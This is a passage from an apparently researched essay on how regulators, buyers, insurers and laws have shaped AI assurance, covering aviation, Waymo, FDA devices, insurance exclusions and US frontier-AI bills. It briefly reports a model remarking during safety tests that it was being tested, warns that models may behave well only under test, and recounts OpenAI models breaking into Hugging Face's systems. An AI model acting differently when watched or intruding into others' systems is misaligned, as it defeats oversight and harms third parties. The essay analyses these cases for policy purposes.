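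Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received the same permission at the same time and lost it within three months. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, which was its safe fallback. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the regulator said the company had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

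Software recalls have become the normal way to correct mistakes in self-driving cars. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars after some drove past stopped school buses. The company could send the correction to every car over the air. In aviation, it would have had to find this problem before carrying passengers, and the regulator might not have let it carry them at all.

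### Are driverless cars safer?

The most detailed published comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers comes from the company's own researchers. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues examined 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They used human crash rates for similar roads in the same areas, adjusted for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90%.

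Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had two claims for bodily injury and nine for property damage. At the human rate, it would have had 26 and 78. The difference was nearly as large when the human drivers had recent cars with modern safety features, so the age of the cars doesn't explain most of it.

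Waymo employees co-wrote both studies, but the gap is too big for small errors in the human figures to explain. The results depend on where Waymo chose to operate and don't cover other companies' cars. They also don't capture every kind of failure. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so many can run into the same difficulty at once, whereas human drivers make mistakes one at a time. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city and the company suspended its service.

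Deaths are too rare to show early on how safe a driverless fleet is. The United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. By the same rule that gives 340 years for an aircraft component, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than average. Waymo had driven about half that distance by September 2025.

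Human driving causes about four deaths per ten million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour. Aviation regulators allow one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours across all of an aircraft's systems. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts deaths and the other counts failures that might kill everyone on board. But they are close enough to suggest that the two industries differ less in how much risk they accept than in when a company has to provide evidence of safety. Waymo could collect its evidence while carrying passengers, whereas an aircraft maker has to provide it before carrying any.

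### Medical devices: similarity and measured accuracy

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, with the same intended use and no new concerns about safety or effectiveness. A company with a new network for spotting strokes on brain scans can compare it with an earlier network that does the same job. The FDA looks at the data, the testing and a description of the software, but nobody has to show how the network's weights produce a diagnosis.

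The first product of a kind has no predecessor to match, so it needs more evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the picture. Its maker had agreed beforehand that the program had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the others. In a trial at ten primary-care sites, with 819 patients in the main analysis, it detected about 87% and cleared about 90%.

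IDx-DR therefore missed about one in eight patients who had the disease. Regulators would never approve an aircraft component that failed so often, but a missed diagnosis is not quite comparable, because the disease can still be caught at the patient's next examination. Many diabetics also never get the recommended eye examination, so the regulator could compare the program with the care that people actually received.

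IDx-DR is also easier to interpret than it had to be. Separate detectors look for particular signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and another program combines their results. A doctor can recognise these signs, though nobody wrote down how the detectors find them. Other makers have obtained clearance for networks without this intermediate step.

Reuters counted at least 1,357 authorised AI devices in February 2026, about twice as many as at the end of 2022. Roughly three-quarters are for radiology. The count doesn't show how many hospitals use the devices, and it includes some that use older kinds of machine learning instead of neural networks.

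A device's authorisation doesn't guarantee that it works well. A study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial. The recalls suggest that the similarity procedure lets through errors that better testing would catch. They don't measure how dangerous trained networks are, because many were for fairly ordinary faults.

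### Letting a device change

For years the FDA authorised only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. A maker that retrained its network often had to apply again. This discouraged improvements, including corrections for patients or scanners missing from the original data.

In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes to a device in advance, and in December 2024 the agency published its final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for AI. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what new risks could result.

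Suppose a company trained a network to detect strokes on scans from two brands of machine and wants to add a third. Its plan might specify 2,000 new scans for training and 500 for testing, and require the new version to detect at least 90% of strokes on scans from the new machine without getting worse on the other two. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise, the old version stays in use. The plan wouldn't cover detecting tumours, because that would be a different use.

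The FAA's rule for learned AI is stricter than the FDA's because it calls for assurance for each new version. The FDA also wants evidence for each version, but it agrees in advance to a plan that sets out what will count, so the maker can do the checking itself. Such a plan can in principle cover automatic changes, but it's much easier to write one for a network that stays fixed between planned updates.

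### Generative models in medicine

Generative models fit the FDA's method badly. A trial can measure the error rate of a program that answers "stroke" or "no stroke". A chatbot can answer an unlimited range of questions, and it may give a different answer if the patient rephrases one. In October 2023 the FDA stated that it had authorised no device that used generative AI or a large language model. In November 2025 it told its advisers, who had met to discuss generative devices for mental health, that it had still not authorised any for that use.

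Foundation models, large networks that developers can adapt to many tasks, have nevertheless begun to enter medicine as parts of narrow products. In early 2025 the FDA cleared software from the company Aidoc that uses such a model to flag possible rib fractures on scans. Aidoc had to show only that the software was good at finding these fractures.

Many doctors use language models that have no authorisation, and some of these products may not need any. Since 2016 American law has exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, but it could be a strong incentive to build analysable systems, because a company can avoid the FDA's review if doctors can follow its software's reasoning.

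But it doesn't require the system to be analysable. A language model might recommend a drug and cite two clinical trials. The doctor can read the trials and judge whether they support the recommendation, but can't tell why the model chose those two, or whether it ignored a third that found serious side effects. Rudin makes a similar complaint about attaching explanations to black boxes. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its interpretation of the exemption, and now tolerates some software that offers a single recommendation. The law encourages makers to provide answers that a doctor can check, which is useful, but they can do that with a trained network.

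### Where the rules held and where they gave way

Aviation is the clearest evidence that a strict rule can last, and the industry has kept operating under one. Any company that wants to sell to airlines in America or Europe has to meet the rule, so no manufacturer gains by putting an unapproved network in a flight-control system.

However, the rule has done airlines little harm. Autopilots were already good, and a computer can get most of the information it needs about other aircraft from radio and radar. The delay to PilotEye is a loss for pilots of small aircraft, who could use help spotting gliders, but it doesn't threaten airlines. Regulators have not yet had to decide whether to keep the rule for a product that is far more useful than the alternatives but impossible to analyse.

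The FDA did face such products in radiology. It still requires evidence before sale, but it adapted by accepting accuracy on a defined task in place of an explanation of how the software works. This follows Russell's principle that makers must show they meet the criteria, but makers can keep using deep learning, which he did not expect. The criteria are much weaker than one failure in 100 million, though, and Russell could reasonably reply that nobody should use them for a system that might threaten millions of people.

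The United States had hardly any federal rules to relax for driverless cars. That was already true decades before trained networks, so the usefulness of driverless cars can't be the cause. Europe requires approval first, and its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles initially allowed only 1,500 of each type a year. At the end of 2025 no European city had a driverless taxi service comparable to those in Phoenix or San Francisco. This is partly because most of the leading companies are American or Chinese, but it is also what one would expect if approval rules slow a technology down. If Waymo's safety figures hold up elsewhere, some of that caution has also led to avoidable deaths.

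Regulators in the three industries have not pushed makers far towards analysable designs. Aviation regulators did the most to preserve the analysable designs already in use, and ACAS X shows that engineers could still improve on those designs within the rules. Where neural networks were much better, makers kept them and regulators asked for safeguards, such as a pilot who can ignore the network's advice, a component that checks the car's path or a trial with a target agreed in advance.

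All of these arrangements depend on knowing what the product is for. Regulators could judge systems that deal with cruising altitude, the gap between two cars or photographs of the eye because each task was defined narrowly enough for them to recognise a failure. Developers sell frontier models for almost any task, so a regulator using the same method would first have to decide which failures to count.

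## Do buyers and insurers reward designs that can be assured?

The maker of an assured system could build a good business without matching frontier models at everything, as long as enough customers will pay for reliability. Suppose a factory is choosing between two control programs. A trained network would save it $1 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million accident, an expected loss of $2 million. An analysable program would save only $600,000 a year, but its chance of causing the accident is 0.01%, an expected loss of $20,000, so the factory should buy the analysable program.

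The argument assumes that the factory knows roughly how often each program fails and would itself have to pay for the accident. Some industries nearly meet these conditions, and companies in them spend money on assurance.

### Chips and cloud services

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong, because five of the 1,066 entries in a table it used were missing. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM said it could be once every 24 days. At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After a public outcry it offered everyone a replacement and took a charge of $475 million.

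Chipmakers then invested in formal verification. AMD had outside logicians prove that its next processor divided correctly. By 2009 Intel's engineers were reporting that proofs had replaced most of the testing for the arithmetic unit of the Core i7. In 2014 Cadence, which sells chip-design software, paid about $170 million for Jasper, a maker of verification tools. The business case is unusually clear because everyone agrees on the right answer to a division, nobody can repair a chip's circuits after selling it, and the maker pays for the recall.

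Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing, has similar reasons. Its engineers reported in 2015 that checking a mathematical model of one of their databases had exposed a bug that could lose customers' data, but only after a particular sequence of 35 steps. Ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to find it. Amazon later spent four years rewriting and verifying the program that decides whether to allow each request to its services, which runs about a billion times a second. The new version, deployed in 2024, was three times as fast as the old one, partly because engineers could optimise the code aggressively and still prove that its decisions hadn't changed. AI has since made such proofs much easier to write.

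Customers insist on proof less often. The Paris transport operator RATP insisted on it for the driverless trains of Métro Line 14, which opened in 1998. The supplier proved that the safety-critical software met its specification, and later tests found no errors in the proved code.

These are real sales and deployments, but none of the buyers was choosing between an analysable system and a better-performing network. Customers for Amazon's chatbot verification tools come closer to making that choice, though they still keep the chatbot. A company supplies its rules, such as a 30-day limit on refunds, and Amazon's software translates them into logic and checks the chatbot's answers against them. A language model helps translate the answers into logic, so the check is only as reliable as that translation.

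### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which ought to favour models that people can understand. In a traditional scorecard, each fact about the applicant adds or subtracts points. If someone falls 30 points short after losing 45 for a recent missed payment and 20 for a high card balance, the lender can give those two reasons.

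FICO, the best-known seller of credit scores, earned about $1.2 billion from them in its 2025 financial year. That is far more than any company makes from verified AI. But it's poor evidence of what lenders will pay for interpretability, because the government-backed companies that buy American mortgages required FICO scores for decades, and lenders have built their systems around them.

Lenders can also comply with the law without an interpretable model. Upstart, an online lending company, uses machine learning on more than 1,000 variables, then calculates which of them most lowered an applicant's chances. Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards applies here, since the stated reasons may not match how the model reached its answer. But the law requires lenders to give reasons, and they will pay for whichever lawful way of producing them leads to the most profitable loans.

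### Regulated buyers are adopting networks anyway

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% were using AI. Foundation models accounted for 17% of the uses. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it. The firms rated most uses as unimportant to their business, but these strictly regulated companies still bought AI that many of them didn't completely understand. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase has given more than 200,000 employees access to language models.

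Hospitals have behaved similarly. In 2024 nearly a third of American hospitals reported using generative AI connected to their patient records, and about a quarter more planned to do so within a year. Both surveys are two years old, and adoption has almost certainly risen since.

Contracts may be better evidence of what buyers value. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a hospital paid $200,000 a year for a chatbot and a mistake by the chatbot cost it $5 million in compensation, it could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. Large companies would refuse such terms from other suppliers, but they routinely accept them from AI developers because the alternative is to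 do without a frontier model. They evidently value capability enough to take on most of the risk themselves.

Buyers also find it hard to compare reliability. A hospital can tell in an afternoon which of two chatbots writes better letters. But to be 95% confident that one of them makes a dangerous dosing error less than once in 10,000 answers, its doctors would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no such error. Few hospitals will do this, so a developer that spent heavily on making errors rarer would have trouble charging more for it. Independent certification could help if buyers trusted the certifier and the developer didn't replace the model soon afterwards.

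### Russell's chain from liability to safety

Russell thinks legal liability could give developers the incentive that buyers don't. In a January 2026 question session, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he argued that companies would need insurance if they had to pay for the harm they cause. Insurers would demand safety processes before providing it, and companies would build safer products to qualify.

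There are good precedents for insurers promoting safer products. When electricity caused fires in people's homes, insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify electrical products. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts that after the Second World War they also founded an institute for road safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Russell believes that certification helped electricity spread, and that assurance could likewise help AI.

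His example of what happens without assurance is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had not treated such a malfunction as catastrophic in its safety assessment, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

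The cost was enormous. Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing’s 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* lists about $20 billion in direct costs:

- $8.6 billion to compensate airlines
- $5 billion in abnormal production costs
- $6.3 billion in higher costs for the programme as a whole

Boeing (2020) reported a net loss of $636 million for 2019, after a profit of $10.5 billion the year before. Russell put the total cost at about $80 billion, which matches direct costs of about $20 billion plus an estimated $60 billion in lost sales. Boeing might have recovered some of those sales later, so the $20 billion in direct costs is the safer figure.

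Russell concluded, "The United States lost its leadership in commercial aviation because of deregulation." The summary adds that Boeing bypassed certification, which is not quite right. The FAA certified the MAX in 2017, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. The case is good evidence that weak assurance can cost a company far more than it saves. Boeing had hurried to compete with a new Airbus, and then lost orders to it.

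The 737 Max case is weaker evidence for Russell's chain, because Boeing was already liable and insured. Carrier Management (2019) reported that Boeing's policy was worth over $2 billion, including up to $500 million for a grounding. The insurers therefore had a financial reason to care about safety, but they didn't prevent the crashes. Neither did the airlines, which are expert buyers and had more than 4,600 of the aircraft on order at the time of the second crash. The grounding cover was only 2.5% of the direct costs, so Boeing had a much larger financial interest in avoiding a grounding than its insurers did. According to Insurance Insider's *Boeing grounding limits cut to $250mn before latest 737 Max debacle*, the limit for a grounding later fell by half.

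The example also gives no reason to prefer analysable software to neural networks. MCAS was ordinary code that did what its designers had specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have prevented the crashes. Assurance would have had to cover the sensors, the pilots' reactions and the specification itself.

### How insurers have responded to AI

Each step of the chain has problems when applied to AI, starting with liability, which is uncertain. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counts a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths and other harm, but quotes the law professor Ryan Calo's view that American courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability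 in 2025. It has extended its product liability rules to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026, but claims under the old rules were rare and seldom succeeded.

Insurance is also scarce. CSIS reports that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

Most of the large insurers have been preparing to exclude AI rather than set safety conditions. More than 60 American insurers asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude it, and by April regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI, two of which apply to injuries and property damage. Verisk, whose subsidiary publishes the exclusions, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. AIG obtained permission but says it has no plans to use it. In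 September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Insurers are pulling back partly for the same reasons that critics distrust deep learning. According to Tom's Hardware, the insurer Mosaic considers the outputs of language models too unpredictable to insure. Another reason is that thousands of customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never face more than 20. But if all 1,000 companies use one model, and any fault in it would affect them all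 at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer could not survive a $1 billion loss.

Exclusions could still favour assurable designs if they applied only to neural networks. The standard ones nearly do this, though unintentionally, because they apply to generative AI but not to scorecards or logic-based planners. A hospital with such an exclusion would lose cover for a chatbot but keep it for a verified pump program. Another insurer, W.R. Berkley, has a much broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover no matter how carefully a developer had verified its system.

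### Does any premium depend on the design?

*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes that insurers charge less for AI that meets safety standards or has a certificate, much as they give discounts to careful drivers. Some new policies move in this direction. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays out if the system misses it. The company evaluated a tool that screens mortgage applications before insuring it. Beazley asks customers how they manage AI before offering cover. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a start-up called Harbor plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk.

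All of these insurers look at how well a system performs or how its owner manages it. None is known to charge less because a system is analysable or comes with a proof. Under Munich Re's method, the system with the lower measured error rate would get better terms, whether it was an analysable design or a network. Harbor's plan resembles runtime assurance, and would add protection to networks without replacing them.

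The new policies are also small. CSIS puts the largest at $25 million to $50 million per customer. There is plenty of demand for cover. In a 2025 survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI. But wanting protection from the financial consequences of failure is different from wanting a system that fails less often.

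Even a large insurance market might not do much for safety. Tech Policy Press points out that insurers' worries about hacking helped make two-factor authentication standard for employees. But CSIS cites research by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity expert Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers mostly competed on price, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By routinely reimbursing ransoms, insurers may also have helped finance the attackers. CSIS thinks better incident data and independent inspection could prevent the same problems with AI insurance. Insurers might then see whether one kind of design produces fewer claims than another.

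### Harm to people outside the contract

Unlike the factory at the start of this section, which had to pay for its own accidents, a frontier developer might cause far more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a risk of 1 in 1,000 each year of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $500 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion a year on removing the risk, even though the benefit to everyone else would far exceed that cost. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) argues for strict liability but acknowledges that no insurer could absorb a failure on this scale.

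People outside the contract also have little influence before an incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that might have required precautions. CSIS reports that Hugging Face afterwards asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to strengthen the community's defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines a partial remedy proposed by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, which combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. If an AI system caused $1 million of damage in a way that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion, a court could add $10 million for the disaster that didn't happen. Developers would then pay for catastrophic risks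 while they still had the money, as long as dangerous behaviour caused smaller accidents first. But courts would have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened, and developers could respond by improving their monitoring instead of changing their designs.

### Where the research money goes

Buyers who want assurance have paid for excellent work on chips, cloud computing and railways, but they haven't caused much AI research to move away from trained networks. Even companies that pay for formal verification invest far more in deep learning. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, about 47 times what Cadence paid for Jasper, a formal verification company. NVIDIA writes some of its security-critical firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal verification, but makes most of its money from chips that train and run neural networks.

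Investors have also begun to fund AI that produces proofs. Harmonic, a company whose AI writes computer-checked mathematics, raised $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Its investors are betting on future sales, so the funding is not evidence of current ones. Harmonic also relies on trained networks to find the proofs. No company trying to build general-purpose AI without such networks appears to have raised a comparable sum.

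## Could a law force developers to change designs?

Customers and insurers have given AI companies little reason to leave deep learning, but a government could order them to. The order could be a design standard, which specifies how to build something, or a performance standard, which specifies what it must achieve. A design standard for a fire wall might require brick at least 20 centimetres thick, while a performance standard might require the wall to hold back a fire for two hours. An inspector can check the brick wall with a tape measure, but the design standard also rules out any better material invented later.

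A law against using neural networks to set drug doses would be a design standard. A law requiring that fewer than one in a million of a dosing program's recommendations be dangerous would be a performance standard, and a network might meet it. Even so, a performance standard can exclude a design if nobody can show that the design meets it. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to every design, but in practice it keeps networks out of the most critical functions. Russell's demand for assurance could have the same effect.

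A technology-forcing rule is one that no current product meets, set by legislators to bring about products that do. A law requiring strong assurance of general-purpose AI would be technology-forcing, since no current system could pass. Governments have previously tried to change how engineers build things, with mixed results.

### The catalytic converter

In December 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut car emissions. New cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models from 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxide than 1971 models from 1976. No car on sale came close to meeting these limits, and Ford's Lee Iacocca warned that the law could halt car production.

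The law set a performance standard, so carmakers could meet it however they liked. Most chose the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe whose metal coating turns harmful gases into less harmful ones. Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter. Lead ruins the coating, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made larger petrol stations sell unleaded petrol from 1974. Most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year.

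The deadlines slipped, though. In 1973, after a court told it to reconsider, the EPA gave carmakers another year and set weaker interim limits. After more delays, the full limit for hydrocarbons took effect in 1980 and the one for carbon monoxide in 1981. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, and carmakers didn't have to meet the original figure until the mid-1990s. The law did produce the technology, but the original limits took effect five or six years late for two of the pollutants and nearly 20 years late for the third.

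California was less successful with a similar rule in 1990. It required 2% of the cars that large makers sold in the state to have no exhaust emissions by 1998, and 10% by 2003. Batteries were still too heavy and expensive, and in 1996 the state dropped the 1998 target. The catalytic converter had been much closer to ready, since Eugene Houdry had patented one in the 1950s and carmakers mainly had to make it last.

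### The Ada mandate

In the 1970s the US Defense Department was paying for software in more than 450 programming languages and dialects. It commissioned a new language, Ada, which was designed to catch mistakes early. For instance, if a programmer declares that an altitude must lie between 0 and 60,000 feet, Ada reports an error when the program tries to store −200. The department required Ada for new mission-critical systems from 1984, and Congress extended the rule to all defence software from June 1991, where this was cost-effective.

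This was a design standard, and it didn't last. Project managers got waivers or used other languages without them. By the 1990s the commercial software market had far outgrown the military one, so most programmers and tools worked with languages such as C. A National Research Council committee advised the department in 1996 to keep the mandate only for weapons and other warfighting software. In April 1997 the department dropped it altogether.

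Ada itself was probably a good choice. In 1995 Stephen Zeigler compared parts of one company's products and found that the Ada code had cost about half as much to develop as the C code and had far fewer bugs, though the company sold Ada tools. The mandate also helped cut the number of languages in military use to 37 by 1996. NVIDIA writes some of its firmware in SPARK, which is based on Ada. But the department couldn't make the rest of the industry invest in the language, and the people running its own projects wanted to use whatever the rest of the industry was using. Advocates of analysable AI would face the same problem if a government required it only for its own purchases.

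### Memory-safe languages

Officials have recently been trying persuasion instead. Many security flaws arise when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Microsoft said in 2019 that such errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by design.

The US National Security Agency recommended these languages in November 2022, and the White House recommended them in February 2024. In October 2024, two federal agencies asked companies that supply software for critical infrastructure to publish, by 1 January 2026, a plan for removing memory errors from their existing products. There was no penalty for ignoring the request.

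Google has the best results so far. It began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages around 2019, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024. Google left most of the old code alone, which suggests that a law could do a lot of good even if it applied only to new software. These results are evidence that memory-safe languages work, but Google started before the official campaign, so they aren't evidence that official pressure makes developers switch.

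### Would the same methods work on AI?

The Clean Air Act had a target that regulators could measure. The EPA ran a car on rollers, collected the exhaust and measured the grams of each gas emitted per mile. But in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected the official test and reduced emissions only while it lasted. AI models may do something similar without anyone having programmed them to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves well only under test would pass a performance standard, and its regulator couldn't rely on observing it in ordinary use to catch the problem, because the worst failures might be rare or irreversible.

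It also helped that a solution was within reach. That is now true of some software, since AI agents have greatly reduced the work of producing proofs. A government could plausibly require makers of firewalls to prove certain security properties by 2030, and a proof checker would measure compliance better than the EPA's rollers did. A similar requirement for chatbots would be more like California's 1990 electric car mandate, but harder to meet, because engineers then knew how to build an electric car and nobody yet knows how to build a chatbot that can be assured safe.

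A regulator must also be able to resist pressure to relax the rules. The 1970 Act allowed fines of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, which was more than most cars cost. Congress wrote the 1975 limits into the statute, so the EPA could postpone them by only a year and carmakers had to ask Congress for anything more. Congress gave in several times, partly because nobody wanted to shut down the car industry. AI companies could also threaten that their industry would shut down if the law were enforced.

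Writing technical limits into a statute is riskier for AI, because they may soon become outdated. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises one bill in Congress for leaving today's safety standards out of the statute. Russell made a similar point in 2023, when the European Union had to add a new section to its draft AI Act because the original didn't account for large language models. He wanted an agency that could write its own rules. Such an agency would keep the standards up to date, but companies could lobby it to weaken them without a vote in Congress.

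Finally, carmakers could not easily avoid the limits, which also applied to imports, because no large maker could afford to leave the American market. But AI developers can use a model internally without selling it, and they may be able to move some work abroad. A law that covered only models offered for sale would therefore miss some of the systems that most worry its supporters.

### Does Russell's 2023 concession still hold?

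Russell conceded in his Senate testimony that regulators had no accepted safe design to mandate and no criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival. His own preferred approach, assistance games, has a machine treat people's wishes as uncertain and learn about them from what people do, but he wrote that it was far from developed enough to serve as a required template.

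His point about templates is now partly out of date. A regulator could require runtime assurance for a machine that can always stop safely, or a proof for a program whose job is easy to specify. But neither is a template for a general-purpose model. Guaranteed Safe AI requires a world model that nobody can write for most of what a chatbot does, and nobody has yet trained a system based on Bengio's Scientist AI design.

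The lack of a criterion is still a problem. Legislators mostly use size instead, which is easy to measure. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An early draft of one American bill covered frontier developers with revenues above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But a small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

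Russell proposed instead to prohibit particular behaviours, such as breaking into other computers. Regulators can recognise a break-in like the one OpenAI's models carried out against Hugging Face in 2026. He also wanted every developer to have a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies, and to use it if the system began replicating itself. He called such rules necessary but not sufficient for safety. A regulator can punish a break-in only after it has happened, and the main model in the Hugging Face case was internal, so there was no product to withdraw from sale.

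### American law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, but it has three serious proposals, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July 2026 bill, whose requirements depended on the developer's size and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and limits). *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that developers would have had 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Hashim and colleagues report that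 Representative Lori Trahan's revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer could comply by disclosing how it manages risks and letting outsiders check.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations for the checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there is no private market for this kind of assurance yet, so the government will have to provide the assurance at first.

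The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, so it could apply to a research model like the one in the Hugging Face case. Models would have to meet government safety standards. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Republican sponsor Celeste Maloy says developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. This is close to Russell's principle, though "homework" could mean anything from a week of testing to a proof.

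SAFE would also let the government require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", so it could slow development without a criterion for identifying the first dangerous model. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once. If the length of task that models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's figures, it will be 32 times as long after 18 months.

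The Trump administration has acted without a new law. Its June 2026 executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (identified in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026) called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls this licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues likewise think MONITOR would in effect make the current approach official.

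If this is a licensing system, it is badly suited to changing designs. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, specified how far carmakers had to cut each gas and by when. An AI company that doesn't know what the government will object to has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but not to spend five years developing an assurable design.

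Six companies have also voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The agreement doesn't set a date for the auditors to finish.

### Europe and China

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. Developers must show that these systems are suitably accurate and robust, and that users can interpret the output. That last requirement could have favoured analysable systems, but the Act doesn't require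 anyone to understand how the system works inside.

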